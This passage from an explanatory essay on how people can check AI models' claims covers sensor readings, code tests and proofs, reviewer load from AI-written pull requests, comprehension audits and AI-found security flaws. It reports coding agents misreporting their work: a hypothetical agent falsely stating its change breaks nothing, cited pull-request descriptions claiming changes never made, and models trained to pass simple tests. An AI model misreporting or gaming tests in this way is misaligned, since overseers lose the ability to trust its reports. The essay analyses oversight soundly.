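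The Decoder describes one proposed remedy, in which software compares each target with public services such as Google Maps and people review only the conflicts. This saves effort but would miss a school that is absent from both the target's records and the public services. Showing beside each claim when someone last confirmed the building's use would also help. That date may be years earlier than the last edit to the building's database entry.

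### Heart traces and misleading sensors

An overseer can sometimes see all of the sensor data at once and still be unable to check a claim about it. An electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, usually fits on one page. *Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations* (Cook, Oh and Pusic, 2020) combined the results of studies that tested how well people read them. Before any extra training, medical students were right about 42% of the time, trainee doctors 56%, practising doctors 69% and cardiologists 75%. These figures are only a rough guide because the tests varied in difficulty. An AI that points to an abnormal heartbeat saves these readers little searching, and it doesn't help a student who can't tell what the abnormality means.

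The recording may also be wrong. If a nurse swaps the wires for the left and right arms, part of the trace comes out upside down, and a reader may see signs of a heart problem that the patient doesn't have. A thermometer stuck at 4°C will produce a log that supports the claim that a vaccine refrigerator never got too warm. An overseer could read every line of that log without finding a mistake. The overseer would learn more by warming the thermometer to see whether the readings change, or by putting a second one beside it.

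People also mislead sensors on purpose. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times, said automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are old and measure a different problem from the one in Minab, where the building was real and in the right place but the record of its use was wrong.

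A second sensor helps if the trick that fools the first doesn't work on it. For example, ships broadcast their positions by radio, and a crew can broadcast a false position. A model that reads only the radio log may report that a ship spent the night in port and correctly cite the log entry, while a satellite image from that night could show an empty berth. Netting that hides a truck from an ordinary camera may not hide its warm engine from an infrared camera, but a decoy with a heater inside could fool both cameras.

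## Checking claims about codebases

A person can check some claims about a program by running it instead of reading it. If a model reports that an online shop charges the wrong tax on gift cards, the overseer can buy a gift card in a test copy of the shop and look at the receipt. This takes minutes however long the program is. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose code had grown to about 6.5 million lines, which would fill about 130,000 pages at 50 lines per page.

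A single run shows only what the program did with one input, so a few runs can't confirm an absence claim, such as the claim that the program never charges the wrong tax.

### Four kinds of evidence about code

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the overseer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Line reference | The line contains what the model reported | That the program uses this line and no other code overrides it |
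| Passing test | The code gave the expected result for the tested input | That the expected result is right and other inputs behave similarly |
| Reproducible failure | The program does what the model reported in at least one case | That the behaviour is a fault, could happen in real use and matters |
| Machine-checked proof | The code meets a written specification for every input it covers | That the specification is right, the proof describes the code people run, and the proof checker works |

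A line reference is an ordinary evidence pointer. Like a citation to clause 14 of a contract, it doesn't rule out an exception somewhere else.

A test runs part of the program with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. If the test comes with a bug fix, the overseer should also run it on the old code, where it ought to fail. A test that passes on both versions is no evidence that the fix worked. The expected result may also be wrong. If one model wrote both the code and the test, it may have made the same mistake in each. Passing a few simple tests is weak evidence that the code is correct if training rewarded the model for passing such tests, as in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues.

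An overseer can plant errors in code to check a set of tests, not just a human reviewer. For example, the overseer changes a plus to a minus and sees whether any test fails.

To demonstrate a reproducible failure, the model supplies steps that make the program go wrong whenever someone follows them. The overseer only needs to repeat the steps, preferably on a computer isolated from anything important, and doesn't need to follow the model's reasoning. The steps may still be unrealistic, for instance if they give a function some text that the rest of the program would always have rejected first.

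A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the code should do, and a proof that the code meets it. A proof checker then verifies each step. The overseer can skip the proof but has to read the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would provably meet it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

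### Why a passing test doesn't prove that nothing else broke

Suppose a company's billing program has a function that turns text into an amount of money. It replaces any comma with a decimal point, so it reads "1,250" from a British customer as 1.25. A coding agent, a model that edits and runs code by itself, changes the function to delete commas instead. It also adds a test to check that "1,250" becomes 1,250. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new, so the agent has fixed the problem.

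But the same function reads invoices from a German supplier, who uses a comma as the decimal mark.

| Text on the invoice | Amount before the change | Amount after the change |
|---|---|---|
| "1,250" from the British customer | 1.25 | 1,250 |
| "12,50" from the German supplier | 12.50 | 1,250 |

The company will now pay 1,250 euros for something that costs 12.50. If none of the program's older tests uses a German invoice, they all pass too, so the test results support the agent's false report that "this change breaks nothing else."

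Testing the code on one German invoice is enough to refute the report, but no practical amount of testing could prove a report like it. Even a function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. A proof that the new code meets its specification might not help either, because the specification could itself require the function to delete commas.

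An easier check is to run the old and new versions on last year's invoices and list every amount that differs. The overseer then reads only the differences, which would include the German invoices. This check can't reveal a problem with a kind of invoice that the company has never received.

Similar mistakes happen in practice. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a study of reviewers at a large software company, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) quote a developer whose team accepted an AI-written fix. The fix solved the original problem but introduced a fault in how people normally view their mail, which the team noticed only afterwards.

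Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. The reviewer sees the changed lines and a description, but a fault may be in code that the change doesn't touch. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing item outside the change. The pattern was similar for pull requests written by people. Reviewers may have considered the surrounding code without mentioning it, so the comments are only a rough sign of how far they looked.

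### Descriptions that don't match the change

A pull request's description is a claim about the code change. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the agent had edited the kinds of file it mentioned, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, were highly inconsistent with the code.

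The measure missed about 45% of the bad mismatches that people found in a sample, and about a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were false alarms. Correcting for both errors gives a rate of roughly 2.4%, though the sample wasn't a simple random one. The measure is also too crude to detect subtle errors, such as a false claim that the billing change wouldn't affect other invoices.

Gong and colleagues classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it had not made, and sometimes no code had changed at all. A reviewer can catch this by looking for the claimed change. Another 22% left out significant changes, which reviewers can find only by reading the code as well as the description.

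Maintainers, the people who run a project, seem to have noticed many of the mismatches. They accepted 28% of the pull requests with badly mismatched descriptions, compared with 80% of the others, but they still merged 115 of the mismatched ones. The share of pull requests with bad mismatches ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, so the average is a poor guide to any one tool.

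### Twice as many changes per reviewer

He et al. followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's head of technology set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

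| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The last share stayed the same while the total tripled, so the typical reviewer gave about twice as many approvals without comment as before. That reviewer still wrote about three reviews a month with comments. So people did roughly as much careful reviewing as before, but it covered a much smaller share of the code. By a rough calculation, the number of pull requests without a written comment from any human reviewer quadrupled.

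He and colleagues found no matching rise in two signs of trouble. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. After merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository (the store for a project's code) within 7 or 14 days.

One explanation is that the lighter review did no harm. Reviewers had approved half of all pull requests without comment even before the company set its goal, and many of those probably needed no discussion. The AI reviewers may also have caught problems that people would otherwise have caught. If the company had started merging a lot of badly broken code, someone would probably have had to undo it quickly, and reverts would have risen.

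But both measures can miss many problems. Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of repairing it. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years. The measure of later fixes leaves out repairs made by a colleague, in another repository or after two weeks. Suppose lighter review lets through one additional serious defect per 1,000 changes, and a fifth of those defects lead to a revert. The revert rate would rise by only 0.02 percentage points, which would be very hard to see in the company's figures.

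Less reassuringly, He and colleagues also estimate that AI use raised bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times the earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

The flat measures are good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is all that He and colleagues conclude from them, but weak evidence that lighter review was harmless. The company could learn more by randomly choosing a few hundred changes that reviewers approved without comment and having experienced engineers review them thoroughly.

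### Reviews on GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and found that 61% had no recorded review. Other AI agents did much of the reviewing, so people had reviewed only about 16% of the pull requests.

These figures seem to depend heavily on the project. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 71% of the agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 65% of people's. By a calculation from the same data, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. The human comments differed more. About a quarter of those on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with fewer than 2% of those on people's.

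A maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, so the lack of a recorded review doesn't prove that nobody read the code. It is also unclear who counts as an independent reviewer. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and approves it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that this is an independent review if the agent is the author, but a developer checking their own work if the agent is a tool. Independent review has become more common if agents count as authors, and much rarer if they count as tools.

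Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026) studied merged pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. After excluding accounts that used automation to submit huge numbers of changes, they found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

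A few very active people can create such a gap. Suppose nine contributors each submit 10 AI-written changes and get 80% of them reviewed, while a tenth submits 60 and gets half of them reviewed. Reviewers then check 68% of the changes, but the average rate per contributor is 77%. The 68% figure is more useful for judging how much unreviewed code enters a project, while the 77% figure is better for judging whether reviewers treat AI-written changes differently.

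Even when people reviewed a change, they commented less per line. By mid-2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and 46% for the others. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying these figures suggests people wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. This resembles what happened at the company with the doubling target.

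Some reviewers are stricter with agents than with people. In five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined, someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. About 95% of the approved pull requests in each group were merged.

### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers in July and August 2026, though not everyone answered every question. Nearly half (47%) said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Asked how this had changed since AI-assisted coding began, 60% said it happened more often and 13% said less often. Asked the same about reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% said they now did this more often and 19% said less often.

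Descriptions of code changes have apparently improved while authors' understanding has got worse. Of the developers surveyed, 47% said that missing context in descriptions had become rarer, and 20% said it had become more common. But 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, and only 26% said less often. A clear description is therefore now weaker evidence that the author understands the code.

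The survey records people's impressions at one company, and only 9% of those invited gave usable answers. Most respondents thought AI had made their own reviews better and faster. But those who used AI for reviewing did not find it easier to keep up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the most to review were the most likely to use it. Automated reviewers may also draw attention to the wrong things. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI assistance helped reviewers find more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious problems they found.

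### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues worry that people at AI companies are losing track of the code they approve. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They propose testing people's understanding directly, in what they call a comprehension audit:

1. Independent auditors choose an important piece of work, sometimes at random, and study it.
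2. They call the people responsible to a meeting, with too little notice for them to learn the material beforehand.
3. Those people explain the design, the code's behaviour and the results. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For every important part, at least one person must understand it well enough to answer questions.
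5. After a failure, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the people responsible have filled the gap.

People don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows. The auditors try to establish what people understood when they approved the work, because anything they learned afterwards would not have helped them catch a mistake.

Random audits are more likely to catch widespread problems than rare ones. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

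So far this is only a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues say it needs a trial at a leading AI company. The audit also tests people instead of code, so the developers of the billing program could explain their function perfectly and still not know about the German supplier. But an audit could reveal whether people who approve a change without comment understood it, which can't be learned from counts of reviews.

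### More reports of security flaws than people can check

Maintainers of open-source software also have to check claims from models outside their projects. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
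| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The outside firms try to reproduce each flaw before they report it, and they had reviewed only about one in six. Anthropic describes this human work as the bottleneck. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

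VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of fixes, with only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that maintainers had received another 4,866. The two counts of fixes are compatible. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the count of 629 includes every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, and that 217 of these also have the status "fixed" in the ledger. It adds that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, which may explain the harsh tone of VulnCheck's article.

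Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes Anthropic as saying it had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, of which 97 had been fixed. By November, the share that maintainers had fixed had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number not yet fixed had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of the unfixed reports were recent, and others may have been wrong.

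The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had to do much of the checking themselves. According to VulnCheck, they rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. The security firms confirmed a much larger share of findings as real, 94%, but that figure covers only findings they reviewed and includes flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Developers have also searched curl unusually thoroughly, so it probably has fewer flaws left to find, and a larger share of reports about it will be false alarms.

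Reproducible evidence moves some of this work from the maintainer to whoever sends the report. KIberblick advises teams to treat a reported flaw as unconfirmed if the report has no reproducible demonstration. In KIberblick's own small search, someone checks every finding and adds evidence that the maintainer can follow. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. The comparison with Glasswing is loose because the projects and flaws differ. Checking each finding first also limits how many reports KIberblick can send.

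Reproducing a flaw shows that it exists, but maintainers still have to decide how serious it is. In an analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Since 26 October 2026, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because its maintainers were receiving too many reports to handle privately.
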